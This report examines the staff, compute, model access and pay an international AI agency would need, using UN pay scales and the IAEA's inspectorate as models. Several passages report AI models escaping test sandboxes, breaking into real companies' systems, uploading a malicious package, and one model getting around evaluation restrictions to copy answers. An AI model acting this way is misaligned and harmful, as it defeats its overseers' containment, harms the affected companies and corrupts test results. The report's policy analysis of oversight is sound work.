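# The Technical Staff, Computing Power and Model Access an International AI Agency Would Need

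## What an international AI agency would do and what each task requires

An international AI agency would be a body that states set up to test, inspect or license the most advanced AI systems. No such body exists. Its work now falls to a few national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to private groups such as METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do. These testers mostly get access to a company's models because the company agrees to it, and governments can block that access. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking US companies from giving the British institute early access to their models, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

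In the autumn of 2026 a group of scientists and a group of political leaders, both reacting to accidents in testing, asked for something more. In July OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek account of the incidents.

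### The two proposals

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, published in October 2026, asks organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to contain those models far more securely, starting by airgapping them (disconnecting them from the internet). About 400 people from 34 countries had signed it by 13 October, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and InfoCom counted 499 names on 19 October. The letter also calls for an international body with a fairly narrow job. The body would standardise good practice for alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) and for forms of containment looser than an airgap, and it would keep a record of containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

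The signatories do not call for this body to test models, audit companies or enter data centres. CNA says they demanded "independent oversight", but that phrase does not appear in the letter.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. If he is right, an international agency would need to hire security engineers above all, whereas the signatories would also want people who study why models come to act on goals that nobody gave them.

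On 21 September, the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched a short joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can draw on trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

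By 22 October, 30 countries and the Commission supported the call, according to Sabah's Turkish report *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October, and experts from interested states are to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. Britain was absent from the launch list, as were the United States and China, home to most of the companies that build the strongest models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text is not binding, does not create an agency and sets no thresholds.

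Støre has compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, retelling an interview Stubb gave to Politico, reports that he would also prefer something like the IAEA, inside the UN, but would leave other forms open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it carries the UN's name. The choice would affect hiring, because a UN agency would ordinarily hire within the UN common system, the shared pay, grades and conditions of the United Nations and most of its related agencies.

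Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed another plan with his G7 counterparts in September, a "technology stability" board that would assess models, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). In Paris on 9 November, several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed independent evaluations and better incident reporting. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

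### What evaluators work with

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards, so developers guard the weights closely. Training and running a model both use compute, the processing power of mostly specialised chips.

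Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and developers charge for use by the token. The bill for an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, therefore follows from simple multiplication:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke out, contains 898 real software vulnerabilities that an AI agent has to turn into working attacks. If, for illustration, an evaluator allowed ten attempts at each vulnerability and a million tokens per attempt, and paid $10 per million tokens, testing one model in one configuration would use about 9 billion tokens and cost roughly $90,000. Models often do better when they can work for longer, so an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability has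 a reason to allow more tokens, which increases the cost.

How much an evaluator can learn also depends on access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal computations or retrain it to see what it does without its safeguards. A black-box test can prove that a model is able to do something. But when a model fails, the evaluator often cannot tell from outputs alone whether the model lacks the ability, the test was poorly designed, or the model was held back by a safeguard that a determined attacker would get around.

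### Five tasks

The leaders' text uses the word "verification", which could cover several jobs that need people with different skills. An agency might set standards, test models, audit developers, inspect data centres and chips, or investigate incidents. Neither proposal includes a staffing plan, so the table gives rough estimates based on the work each job involves.

| Task | Skills | Compute | Access |
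|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | AI researchers and security engineers who know current practice; measurement specialists; drafters | Little, mainly to try out a proposed test or safeguard | None for drafting; black-box access to several models for trials |
| Testing models | Research engineers who build tests; specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry; statisticians | The most of the five, rising as models work longer on each task | Black-box access before release, preferably including a version without safeguards; white-box access for questions about internal workings |
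| Auditing developers | Auditors, security assessors and lawyers; AI researchers who can judge technical evidence | Little, enough to repeat a sample of the developer's tests | Internal records, staff and systems; black-box access for spot checks |
| Inspecting data centres and chips | Hardware, network and power engineers; supply-chain and satellite-image analysts | Very little for counting chips; a good deal for recomputing part of a training run | Sites, chip inventories and usage logs; weights only for recomputation |
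| Investigating incidents | Digital forensics specialists, security engineers, AI researchers | Moderate and in bursts, for searching logs and replaying events | Full logs, the exact version of the model and the environment it ran in |

Drafting standards is inexpensive, but testing whether they work can require some of the staff and compute of a testing body. The standard that the scientists most want is one for containing a model that keeps some connection to the internet. The only convincing way to find out whether such a barrier holds is to put a strong model behind it and have the model try to get out. A standards body would have to run that trial or pay someone else to.

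Testing makes the heaviest demands, partly because a bad test can be falsely reassuring. An evaluator who writes poor instructions or withholds a useful tool will record a low score and may conclude that the model is weak. A high score can also mislead. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of an isolated environment built on the UK institute's testing framework and copied the answers from GitHub, a public code repository. A score obtained that way reflects weaknesses in the restrictions more than the model's skill. A testing team therefore needs security engineers to protect its tests, as well as secure premises. The scientists' advice to airgap cyber-capable models also applies to organisations that test them, as the agency would.

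Auditors check the developer's claims, records and procedures against a standard, whereas evaluators test the model itself. Much of this is ordinary audit work, such as reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. Technical claims are harder to audit. If a developer says "we tested the model for dangerous biological knowledge and found none", an auditor with no background in AI can confirm that the test took place, but not that it was done well. Auditors also need a settled standard, so auditing can hardly be the agency's first task.

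Inspecting data centres is the task closest to what the IAEA does. Large clusters of chips use a lot of power, occupy big buildings and come from a few suppliers, so inspectors have physical things to count. From a chip count, inspectors can work out what an owner could train, but they learn little about what the owner did train. To check a declared training run, they could take saved copies of the weights from two points in the run, recompute the training between them and compare the results. They would need the developer's data and weights as well as its chip inventory, and few developers would readily share their data or weights.

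An agency investigating AI incidents would depend on evidence held by developers, as Anthropic's review of its own test runs shows. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic, and an outside investigator would have had little to go on until Anthropic searched its logs. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, compares the proposed body's work to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns, and adds that countries can share reports without adopting a single set of rules, Arab48 reports. But an air crash leaves wreckage, while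 the evidence of an AI incident may consist of a log on the developer's servers, if the developer kept one. A small secretariat could record failures, but explaining them would take forensic staff.

The leaders would also have their institution call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Diplomats can organise the meeting, but someone has to test the model to establish that it has crossed the threshold.

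### Expertise in-house, borrowed or bought

An agency need not employ everyone it relies on. It could borrow people through secondment, a temporary posting in which they keep their original employer, or take on cost-free experts, specialists whom a member state pays. It could also buy tests from private evaluators or accept the findings of national institutes. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, leaned towards accepting national findings at the October meeting. Sabah reports that he called for countries to recognise one another's safety evaluations and for the existing international network of AI institutes to admit every willing country.

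Borrowing staff can be cheaper and faster than hiring them. An agency may need a virologist for only three weeks a year, which would make a permanent post wasteful. Hiring takes months, and practical knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly, so a person on loan from an institute or a developer may know things that a permanent employee hired five years ago does not. Governments already work this way. Norway, which helped to write the call, agreed with Britain on 12 November to explore sharing the UK institute's testing and evaluation practice, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's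 *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The argument for permanent staff is that they would be more independent and would retain knowledge from one model to the next. A private evaluator may depend on developers for access and for its next contract, and an official on secondment returns to a government with its own interests. National institutes can also be subject to outside pressure. The American block on early access for the British institute would have affected any agency that relied on the institute's results. A team that has tested a developer's last three models knows which of the developer's assurances held up, and an agency loses that knowledge when the team leaves.

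An agency that contracts out technical work is exposed to its contractors' mistakes. The Claude breaches happened because a testing partner's environment was accidentally left connected to the internet, and Anthropic did not catch the error in time despite having many engineers. An agency with no engineers would have been in a worse position. It needs permanent staff who can tell a sound test from a poor one, whoever runs the test. The number of permanent staff depends on the task. Borrowed experts who meet a few times a year could do most of the work on standards. Audits and investigations are least suited to borrowed staff, because the people with the right knowledge often have a stake in the finding.

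To build such a core, an agency would have to solve three problems, and existing bodies have faced parts of each. It would have to recruit people whom the developers also want, and keep them long enough to be useful. It would need enough compute, and close enough access to models it does not own. Even with good staff and access, it would still need a way to reach a sound judgment about a system that is better than its staff at the work they are testing.

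## International civil service pay and frontier laboratory pay

If states put the agency inside the UN, as Stubb would prefer, it would probably not set its own salaries. The UN common system covers about 30 organisations and around 131,000 staff, whose pay and benefits cost $15.8 billion in 2024, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *A UN Civil Service Worth Paying For* (2026). The shared pay scales stop these organisations from bidding against each other and make it easier for staff to move between them. Under these scales, a specialist in testing AI models would earn the same as any other specialist at the same grade.

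### Who sets the pay

The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) regulates the system. The UN General Assembly appoints the commission's fifteen members (CEB, *International Civil Service Commission*). The commission recommends salary scales, and the Assembly decides on them.

The UN bases professional staff salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service so that it can recruit from every member state. This rule, known as the Noblemaire principle, dates from the League of Nations. A passage quoted in casquebleu's *Are UN staff actually overpaid?* argues that lower salaries would have made it impossible to hire British staff of the required standing. Since 1945 the benchmark has been the US federal civil service. After adjusting for the cost of living, UN net pay in New York should be 10 to 20% above US federal pay in Washington. ICSC (2026) reported in July that the gap is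 now 17%.

The commission has to act when the gap reaches 17%. If rising prices in New York would push the gap higher, the commission holds down UN pay there and scales back UN pay everywhere else to match. In February, ICSC (2026) set the New York pay index at 175.6, rather than the 179.3 that living costs alone would have produced.

The size of the gap depends partly on method. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the result changed with assumptions about whom to compare. *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026), by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, cites an ICSC study that counted benefits as well as salaries and found the American package more generous at 21 of 25 duty stations.

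The bigger difficulty for an AI agency is that the procedure compares UN pay only with government pay. In 2025 ICSC looked for a better-paying civil service than the American one and found that Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands paid between 25.6 and 36.4% less. It kept the United States as the model. AI developers could therefore double their salaries without changing the UN scale, unless the US government raised its own pay in response.

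### What a specialist would earn

Professional staff hold grades P-1 to P-5, and directors hold D-1 or D-2. Within each grade, staff move up in steps as they serve longer. A P-4 at the IAEA needs an advanced degree and seven years of relevant experience, and a P-5 needs ten years, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff*. Both grades are open to specialists who don't manage anyone, so their pay is a reasonable guide to what an experienced evaluator would earn.

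ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives a P-4 at step 1 a gross salary of $109,324 in 2026. The UN deducts "staff assessment", an internal tax, at 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the remaining $9,324. That leaves a net salary of $86,027. Most countries charge no income tax on UN salaries. The United States taxes its own citizens' UN salaries, but the UN normally reimburses them for the tax.

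Staff also receive post adjustment, a percentage of net base salary that varies with local prices. It is meant to make a salary buy about as much in each city as it would in New York. In April, ICSC (2026) put the figure for Switzerland at 89.4%, which nearly doubles base pay.

Dividing a tax-free salary by one minus the tax rate gives the equivalent taxed salary. The table uses a rate of 35%, roughly what a single person earning $250,000 in San Francisco pays in federal, state and payroll taxes.

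The organisation also makes a pension contribution of 15.8% of "pensionable remuneration", a notional sum well above the net salary. Interpolating in the scale that ICSC issued for February 2026 gives pensionable remuneration of about $200,000 for a new P-4 and $242,000 for a new P-5. Staff who live outside their home country can also claim an education grant for their children, and the last row assumes $20,000 for one child.

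| First step, Geneva, US dollars a year | P-4 | P-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net base salary | 86,027 | 103,165 |
| Post adjustment at 89.4% | 76,908 | 92,230 |
| Net pay | 162,935 | 195,395 |
| Pre-tax equivalent of net pay | 250,700 | 300,600 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 31,500 | 38,200 |
| Package without children | 282,200 | 338,800 |
| Package with one education grant | 313,000 | 369,600 |

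Net pay here is before deductions for the official's own pension contribution and health insurance. The table leaves out relocation payments because they cover the cost of moving. ICSC found that shipping a household cost the organisations an average of $19,138 between 2021 and 2023.

In dollars, the same officials would take home nearly a fifth less in Vienna than in Geneva, with a new P-4 receiving about $132,500 and a new P-5 about $158,900. These figures are based on Austria's post adjustment of 56.5% in December 2025 (Pagan, 2025, *Post adjustment classification memo for December 2025*). They also allow for a revision the following month, when the UN moved 1.6% of post adjustment into base pay without changing anyone's total (put into effect by Pagan, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026*).

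UN pay in Geneva therefore looks better than it is, because much of the extra money goes on Swiss prices. At New York's February index, a new P-4 would take home about $151,000, equivalent to $232,000 before tax. The New York figure is probably the fairer comparison for someone weighing the job against one in an expensive American city.

### Setting it beside a developer's offer

Developers pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). Employees usually receive the equity over several years, and its value depends on what the company is worth when they can sell. A package described as "$4 million" might consist of a $400,000 salary and $600,000 in shares each year for four years. The salary alone would be 1.2 times a P-5's annual package in Geneva, and each year's salary and shares together would be 3 times that package.

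Reports of very large offers need similar care. An offer that a candidate turned down, or that a rival company described, is weaker evidence than a contract or a company's accounts. A signing bonus is paid once, so it should be averaged over the years the person is expected to stay.

The next table divides a range of yearly offers, including salary and equity, by the Geneva packages for staff without children. The offers are illustrative round numbers, not any developer's actual pay.

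| Assumed yearly offer | Multiple of P-4 package | Multiple of P-5 package |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| $600,000 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| $1 million | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| $3 million | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| $10 million | 35 | 30 |

Larger salaries are taxed at higher rates, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat narrower than these multiples. The UN is competitive with an offer of $300,000, and a family with school-age children might do better there. It cannot compete with an offer of $1 million, and promotion would not help much, because the pay scale is so compressed that no grade offers three times a P-4's package. An under-secretary-general, near the very top of the UN, has a net base salary of $173,372, about twice that of a new P-4.

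The grading rules put young candidates at a further disadvantage. An engineer with a doctorate and four years of excellent work on frontier models would be three years short of the experience the IAEA requires for a P-4. As a P-3 in Geneva, that engineer would start on about $135,000 net, roughly $28,000 less than a P-4.

A higher salary cannot fully solve the problem of equity. An evaluator who owned shares in a developer would profit from a favourable finding, so the agency would presumably make recruits sell their shares. Recruits who left a developer early might also forfeit shares they had not yet received. The agency could compensate them in cash, but finance ministries would find it hard to defend using public money to replace shares promised by a private company.

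### Do states accept higher scales?

Many of the governments that complain about UN salaries also belong to international institutions that pay more. At the World Bank, net pay was 30.2% above the UN common system's in 2025, down from 36.6% in 2020, according to the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC). At the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, the advantage was 26.0%, down from 28.2%.

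Some ICSC commissioners objected to comparing UN pay with pay at the World Bank and the OECD. They argued that the World Bank generates income and the OECD relies on voluntary contributions, while member states fund the UN through compulsory assessed contributions. The commission's secretariat replied that all three recruit in the same labour market and have broadly similar aims in setting pay. The World Bank's example suggests that states will tolerate higher salaries, but perhaps more readily when the money does not come directly from their national budgets. An AI agency that charged developers for licences or tests would have its own income, but it would depend on the companies it was judging unless states made the fees compulsory and fixed them in advance.

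A premium as large as the World Bank's would only partly close the pay gap. Adding 30.2% to a new P-5's net pay in Geneva would raise it to about $254,400. A $1 million offer would still be worth 2.3 times the package, down from 3 times without the premium.

### Ways around the scale

The mildest change would be to grade more of the agency's technical posts at P-5 and count skill in place of some years of experience. Moving from P-4 to P-5 raises net pay in Geneva by about $32,000 a year, and it would not require a new pay scale.

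Special pay rates for hard-to-fill occupations would go further. The ICSC scale sets pay by grade, with no separate rates by profession. The US civil service, on which the UN models its pay, does have such rates, so a similar rule for AI specialists would arguably fit the Noblemaire principle. But to match an offer of $600,000, a P-4 in Geneva would need about $370,000 net, more than the $328,000 an under-secretary-general receives there.

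An agency could avoid the limits of its salary grades by hiring consultants. The IAEA hires people for short assignments and consultancies of one month to less than a year. At a rate of $1 million a year, three months of a consultant's work would cost $250,000. That could be a sensible price for designing a difficult biology test, but consultancies would be a poor way to employ the agency's permanent core staff.

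The agency would have the most freedom to set pay if its founding treaty kept it outside the UN common system, with its own salary scale and pension. States could still tie it to the UN in other ways, and the freedom to set pay may be the most important reason to choose such an arrangement. This is best done at the start, because staff hired under common-system rules would have pensions and contracts that were hard to change later. Even then, the states on the governing board would approve the budget and could copy the UN scale out of habit or to save money.

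### The objections

Fairness among staff is the most serious objection to a special rate. A lawyer who negotiates access to a model and an engineer who tests it may hold the same grade and depend on each other's work, yet the engineer could earn more than twice as much. Other UN bodies that need AI specialists would also ask for the same exemption, and the common system exists partly to stop UN bodies from competing for staff on pay. An agency outside the common system would avoid that problem, but the pay gap among its own staff would still be unfair.

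Funders are also reluctant to pay more. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, after cuts of about 15% in funding and nearly 19% in posts, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025). The American delegate welcomed the shrinking of a "bloated bureaucracy". FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* (2026) records that the General Assembly has asked ICSC to explore a lower target for the gap with US pay. ICSC has postponed its answer until 2028 and proposed freezing net pay in New York until the end of that year. If the Assembly agrees, an agency founded in 2027 would start recruiting during the freeze.

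Some governments may be open to pay reform. In *The UK will press for practical reforms that improve the UN’s effectiveness*, Young (2026), Britain's ambassador to the Assembly, called the current pay review a chance to secure a "modern, fair, and sustainable compensation package". But he also said Britain looked forward to proposals for fewer senior posts.

The sums are fairly small. Raising the pay of 100 P-4 engineers in Geneva to $370,000 net would cost about $21 million a year, or 0.6% of the UN's regular budget. Funders would more likely resist the precedent than the cost, since every other organisation has some occupation it finds hard to fill.

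Several ICSC commissioners doubt that pay matters so much. They said that the organisation's values motivate UN staff, and that drawing attention to higher pay elsewhere could damage morale. A 2023 staff survey partly supports their view. According to the Center on International Cooperation, professional staff ranked pay third among their reasons for joining, second for staying and only sixth for leaving. However, ICSC had no data on recruitment and retention, and the survey covered only people who had taken UN jobs, so it excluded engineers who saw the salary scale and chose not to apply.

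## The IAEA: recruiting, training and rotating nuclear inspectors

Støre and Stubb both cite the IAEA as a model, and few international bodies have as much experience running an inspectorate. Its Department of Safeguards checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The department's staff are on UN pay scales, so its record also shows what a technical agency can achieve on those salaries.

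The most recent figures come from several IAEA publications and cover slightly different years.

| Department of Safeguards | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 848, from 95 countries | 2023 |
| Inspectors regularly in the field | about 275 | undated |
| Regular budget | €162 million | 2023 |
| Extra contributions | €28 million | 2023 |
| Facilities and other locations covered | 1,367 | 2023 |
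| Days in the field | more than 14,000 | 2023 |
| States covered | 190 | 2024 |
| Inspections and other field checks | more than 3,000 | 2024 |

The staff, budget and facility numbers are from the IAEA's summary of 2023, the inspector count is from an IAEA brochure, and the 2024 totals are from the IAEA's annual statement. NEI Magazine quotes the head of the department on the days in the field. Press reports often give higher inspector counts. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, gives 800, which is close to the size of the whole department.

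The department therefore has about three staff for every inspector, and each inspector spends an average of 51 days a year in the field. Its total budget is roughly €690,000 per inspector, several times what an inspector earns. Much of the money pays for analysts, laboratories and equipment, including 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. An AI agency that budgeted only for its evaluators' salaries would badly underestimate its costs.

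### From the vacancy notice to the first day

A new inspector typically joins at P-3, one grade below the experienced specialists in the pay comparison above. The IAEA's April vacancy notice, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), requires a bachelor's degree in physics, chemistry, engineering, information analysis or international relations, with a specialisation relevant to nuclear technology. Candidates also need five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, and the ability to write analytical reports in English. The IAEA is willing to hire people who know the nuclear industry and teach them how to inspect it, so experience of verification is desirable but not essential.

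For the 2025 intake, the IAEA offered a starting salary of $64,121 plus a post adjustment of $38,344, or about $102,500 a year tax-free in Vienna. The IAEA is not short of applicants at this level of pay. Across the organisation, it received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025, according to its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

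The IAEA hires slowly, taking six to nine months on average to process a vacancy after the application deadline. It advertised the P-3 post on 23 April 2025 and accepted applications until 11 June. The training course runs from March to August 2026, so a successful candidate would finish basic training about 16 months after the advertisement. The IAEA can keep a roster of already approved candidates to save time on later vacancies.

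The IAEA must also consider nationality when hiring. Its statute puts efficiency, competence and integrity first, but requires it to recruit from a wide range of countries and to consider how much each member contributes. Relative to their shares of the regular budget, North America is 31 staff short and the Far East is 52 short. An AI agency with the same imbalance would have too few people from the United States and China, where the most relevant experience is.

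The IAEA currently struggles to fill posts mainly because it is short of money. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, an increase it blamed on budget constraints that had delayed recruitment. Over those two years it made 175 appointments and lost 249 people. The United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. An AI agency funded in a similar way would rely on the same two governments, and if they paid late, it could lack the staff to test their companies' models.

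### Learning to inspect

New inspectors take the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which lasts six months and has ten modules. Eleven inspectors completed the course in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began it in March 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA also ran three comprehensive inspection exercises in the year to June.

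Trainees need to practise in real nuclear facilities, which the IAEA has to borrow from member states. Of the 78 training sessions it gave safeguards staff that year, 34 took place outside Vienna, mainly at such facilities. Inspectors there learn to prepare, carry out and report on an inspection. They check whether a plant matches the design the state has declared, and they rehearse "complementary access", visits that help the IAEA look for activities a state has not declared. Sessions at headquarters focus more on analysing information. The IAEA calls access to facilities critical to this training, and more than 60 of its joint projects with member states involve training.

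An AI agency could build its own practice environments more cheaply than the IAEA could build a reactor. But it would have trouble reproducing developers' internal systems, so it would probably have to ask developers to let trainees work on the real ones.

After the course, P-4 inspectors mentor the new P-3s on the job, a duty listed in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P4)*. The new inspectors compare a plant's records with the reports the state sent to the IAEA, take samples, calibrate instruments and service the surveillance equipment. They write up the results and help assess whether all the information about the country is consistent. With more experience, an inspector can take charge of the file on a site or coordinate the evaluation of a whole country.

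Some inspectors go on to more specialised work. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)*, for instance, dissolves samples of nuclear material, separates their chemical components and measures them by mass spectrometry. At P-5, a senior inspector plans inspections, supervises other staff and identifies gaps in their training. The IAEA asks candidates for this job to have at least ten years of nuclear experience, a driving licence and the strength to carry cumbersome equipment. Safeguards staff could choose from 47 courses in the year to June 2025.

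### The state's right to refuse an inspector

An inspector cannot enter a country's nuclear plants until its government has accepted that person, a step called designation. Under the standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, the director general sends the government the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, the IAEA proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer them to the 35-state Board of Governors.

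The procedure is easier for the IAEA if a state has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Such a state has three months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. The IAEA had additional protocols in force with 144 states in June 2025.

A government can also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later. Iran did so in September 2023 for several inspectors, who Grossi said were about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there. The IAEA could still send others, but they lacked the same experience with Iran's enrichment plants.

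An AI agency would have to decide whether governments or developers could refuse individual evaluators. A developer might reasonably object to someone who worked for a rival until last year. But if it could object without giving a reason, it could also remove the evaluators who knew its models best. The agency could accept objections only for conflicts of interest or security concerns, set a short deadline for raising them, and treat silence as consent. This would protect developers' legitimate interests with less harm to the agency's work.

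### Leaving after seven years, or later

The IAEA intends most professional staff to stay for a limited time. A first contract normally lasts three years, and the maximum stay "shall normally be seven years". The IAEA says it rotates staff so that member states get their nationals back with new expertise and the agency gets a steady supply of people with fresh knowledge.

The word "normally" allows exceptions, and the staffing figures suggest that there are many. If nobody stayed longer than seven years, all 1,136 regular professionals employed in June 2025 would have left by June 2032. The IAEA expected only 360 to leave in that time because they would reach retirement age or were already on their final contract. That forecast leaves out resignations and people whose next contract will be their last. But even actual departures over the previous two years, 249 in total, averaged only about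 11% of the professional staff a year. With a strict seven-year limit and a stable workforce, at least 14% would have to leave each year.

The size of the introductory course also suggests that many inspectors stay well beyond seven years. The IAEA would need about 39 recruits a year to replace 275 inspectors every seven years, but each of its recent classes had eleven. The shortage of money may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

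Their experience would be hard to replace. An inspector who has visited a plant for years knows its layout, how its operators usually keep their records and which past discrepancies turned out to be innocent. A successor can read the file but will not know everything the previous inspector noticed. The department stands to lose some of this experience even when it keeps people longer, because 30 of the 78 regular professionals due to reach retirement age across the IAEA between 2025 and 2027 work there.

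The IAEA tries to keep some of this knowledge in its records. Its online portal for correspondence with governments, launched in 2017, stores past exchanges, and the department has recently made knowledge management a main subject of its internal audits. The IAEA could also bring back former inspectors for particular jobs on its short-term contracts.

The IAEA's recruitment criteria favour people who have already been inspectors. It wants its senior inspectors to have extensive experience of planning and carrying out inspections and complementary access, which few people could have acquired outside the IAEA and the regional inspectorates that work with it. Yet the notice for the post also includes the seven-year limit. Someone who had spent six years as an IAEA inspector would be an obvious candidate but, on a strict reading, would have only a year left to serve.

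The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects the chemical industry, has a stricter policy. It describes itself as a non-career organisation and limits professional staff to seven years in total. The limit makes departures predictable and stops a small group from holding the best posts for decades, but it also forces the OPCW to let good inspectors go while it still needs them. In September 2013, when the OPCW had to arrange the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons within months, its Executive Council authorised it to rehire, at short notice, inspectors whose terms had recently expired.

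Rotation would help an AI agency keep its technical knowledge current, but the agency would lose what departing staff had learned about particular developers. Many nuclear inspectors can return to a government ministry or a national laboratory when they leave, whereas the obvious next employer for an AI evaluator would be one of the developers that the agency tests. An evaluator with a year left on a final contract might hesitate to antagonise a future employer. A fixed limit on service would therefore need to come with restrictions on taking such jobs, and probably with some pay during the waiting period.

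### Borrowing people, equipment and laboratories

The department gets much of its specialist help through member state support programmes, in which governments provide money, equipment, expertise or access to facilities for particular projects. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission contributed to 281 such projects, according to the IAEA. The American programme supplied a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. Germany's programme provided software for a new handheld radiation detector, and Australia's developed computer vision for a robot that checks spent fuel in storage ponds.

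States can also contribute expertise to the IAEA's methods. To estimate how quickly a country could produce material for a bomb, the department needed a standard description of a secret nuclear facility. Specialists from 13 states, including Russia and the United States, worked with the European Commission and the IAEA to define one, with standard processing times and a list of the equipment and knowledge required. An AI agency could similarly ask governments to help define a standard attacker, specifying the skills, money and computing power of someone trying to misuse a model. Evaluators in different countries would then at least test for the same danger.

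The department also shares its laboratory work. It has two laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, one for nuclear material and one for environmental samples, such as dust that might contain traces of uranium. It also relies on a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States have laboratories in the network. To check that the laboratories' results agree, the IAEA runs regular comparison exercises and uses reference materials, which are samples of known composition.

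This arrangement would suit an AI agency. Several national institutes could run the same test on the same model, while the agency ran it too and investigated any differences. The agency could also train small models with hidden abilities and see which institutes found them, much like using reference materials. These comparisons would be harder to control than chemical ones, because institutes using a model over the internet may get different versions or settings without realising it, whereas laboratories that receive parts of one uranium sample have the same material.

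Besides providing cost-free experts, member states funded 57 junior professional officers at the IAEA in the two years to June 2025. The department began another scheme, TechTrack, in 2024 and is seeking outside funding for up to 20 junior technical posts. These arrangements let the department add staff without waiting for a larger regular budget, but donors can decide which posts to fund and when to stop. The IAEA also had 280 consultants in June 2025 and has tightened the rules on their conflicts of interest.

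The department is using this kind of outside support to look for AI skills. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has published the IAEA's job description for an *Artificial Intelligence Engineer*, a P-3 post in Vienna, in a file labelled as a cost-free expert position. The money for the post would come from outside the regular budget. Candidates need a degree in engineering or computer science and at least five years of work with AI tools, including three in data engineering. The engineer would adapt open-source language models to the department's needs and connect them to its documents, so that analysts could search the documents and get answers with citations. The system would run on the department's own computers.

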